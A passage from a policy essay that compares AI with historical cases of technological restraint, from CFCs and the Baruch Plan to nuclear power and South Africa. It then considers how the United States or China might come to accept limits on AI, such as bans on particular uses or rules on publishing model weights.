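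The strongest objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology. Of the seven cases, CFCs come closest to this, with uses from refrigerators to electronics, but manufacturers could replace them one use at a time. *The Tragedy of Productivity* adds that governments' competition for military advantage and companies' competition for profit both drive AI, and that either would continue if the other stopped.

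Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the cases differ, because we can also learn from failures. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China could see a limit on AI that froze the American lead in the same way. This is a good defence of using history for ideas and warnings, but using it for predictions requires the cases to resemble each other in whatever caused the outcome. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), nuclear policy is a satisfactory template for AI, but humanity cannot yet achieve such arms control safely.

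Writing on Verfassungsblog in 2022, Maas argues that states have held back from technologies more often than people at the time expected, and not only because of technical failure but also because of infighting, treaty commitments and public pressure, among other reasons. But he concedes that AI lacks features that helped in the past. Many abandoned projects needed years of work before they could earn anything, belonged to a single institution, or faced a hostile public. AI makes money at every stage, and many companies build it. Public hostility has grown in the United States since he wrote. Restraint can also lapse. Maas counts American plans for missile defences in space among the abandoned projects, but Golden Dome has revived the idea.

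*Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list by the research group AI Impacts, includes a closer parallel to a general-purpose technology, nuclear power. Some countries have rejected it after local protests grew into national movements, at an estimated loss of 1 to 10 billion dollars and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. However, those countries had other sources of electricity, and no rival could use its own reactors to dominate them. The example shows that public opposition can defeat a valuable technology, but not that it can do so when the technology has no substitute.

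### When a leading state might support a limit

A ban on particular uses is the most likely limit, and it would resemble Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons. The United States and China could put in writing their statements on nuclear launches and major military operations, and add a promise not to use AI to design pathogens. Both would keep all other uses of AI, as Nixon kept chemical weapons. Leaders would also gain credit. Scott Bessent counted the November understanding among the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia, according to a Reuters report in Military Times (2026). A published text that defined "major military operation" would make a ban look more likely. A ban would become less likely if either military came to depend on systems that must act faster than an officer can approve.

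An accident might lead to a rule on some act that outsiders can see, as Russia's anti-satellite missile test did in 2021. The most obvious act to restrict is publishing the weights of very capable models. The leading American companies keep the weights of their best models private, so Washington would give up little, as it did with anti-satellite tests. China, which uses open models to win friends abroad, would probably see the rule as aimed at it. Agreement would be more likely if an open model caused harm in both countries and they used their incident channel to establish the cause together. If each blamed the other, the accident would give both another reason to race.

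A broader limit could come about the way the Montreal Protocol did. Congress would first have to threaten American companies with strict domestic rules, and the companies would then want their Chinese competitors bound by the same rules, as DuPont wanted ICI to be. The strongest evidence of this would be a law that lets the government cap capabilities, followed by several large developers asking for a treaty. Laws that dealt only with chatbots, jobs and electricity prices would be evidence against it. China would also need a reason to join, as India did in 1990. An American offer of advanced chips in return for inspections would be the clearest sign that Washington was serious.

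A president could also postpone a decision, as Erlander did. If a law required approval for each larger model, the government could keep asking for more tests without announcing a ban. This would work only if there were a better use for the money, as the new fighter was in Sweden, and if China's models were not catching up.

In Australia, the market for whale products failed before the government acted, and the same could happen with the largest AI models. If companies could not earn back what they spent, they would stop training bigger models, and governments would lose little by banning them. Cancelled data centres and falling capital spending would be signs of this. But armed forces might continue the work, and both countries could use idle chips to restart quickly.

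In China a reversal would more probably come from the top, as in South Africa. Xi or a successor might conclude that an AI nobody controls also threatens the Communist Party's hold on power, and would need to persuade few people outside the leadership. De Klerk acted when Cuban troops were already leaving Angola, and Beijing would probably also want outside pressure to ease first, especially the chip controls. If Chinese leaders began to describe loss of control as a danger to the state and let foreign inspectors into a data centre, that would be a strong sign of a reversal. Continued efforts to close the gap with the United States would suggest that they still see falling behind as the greater danger.
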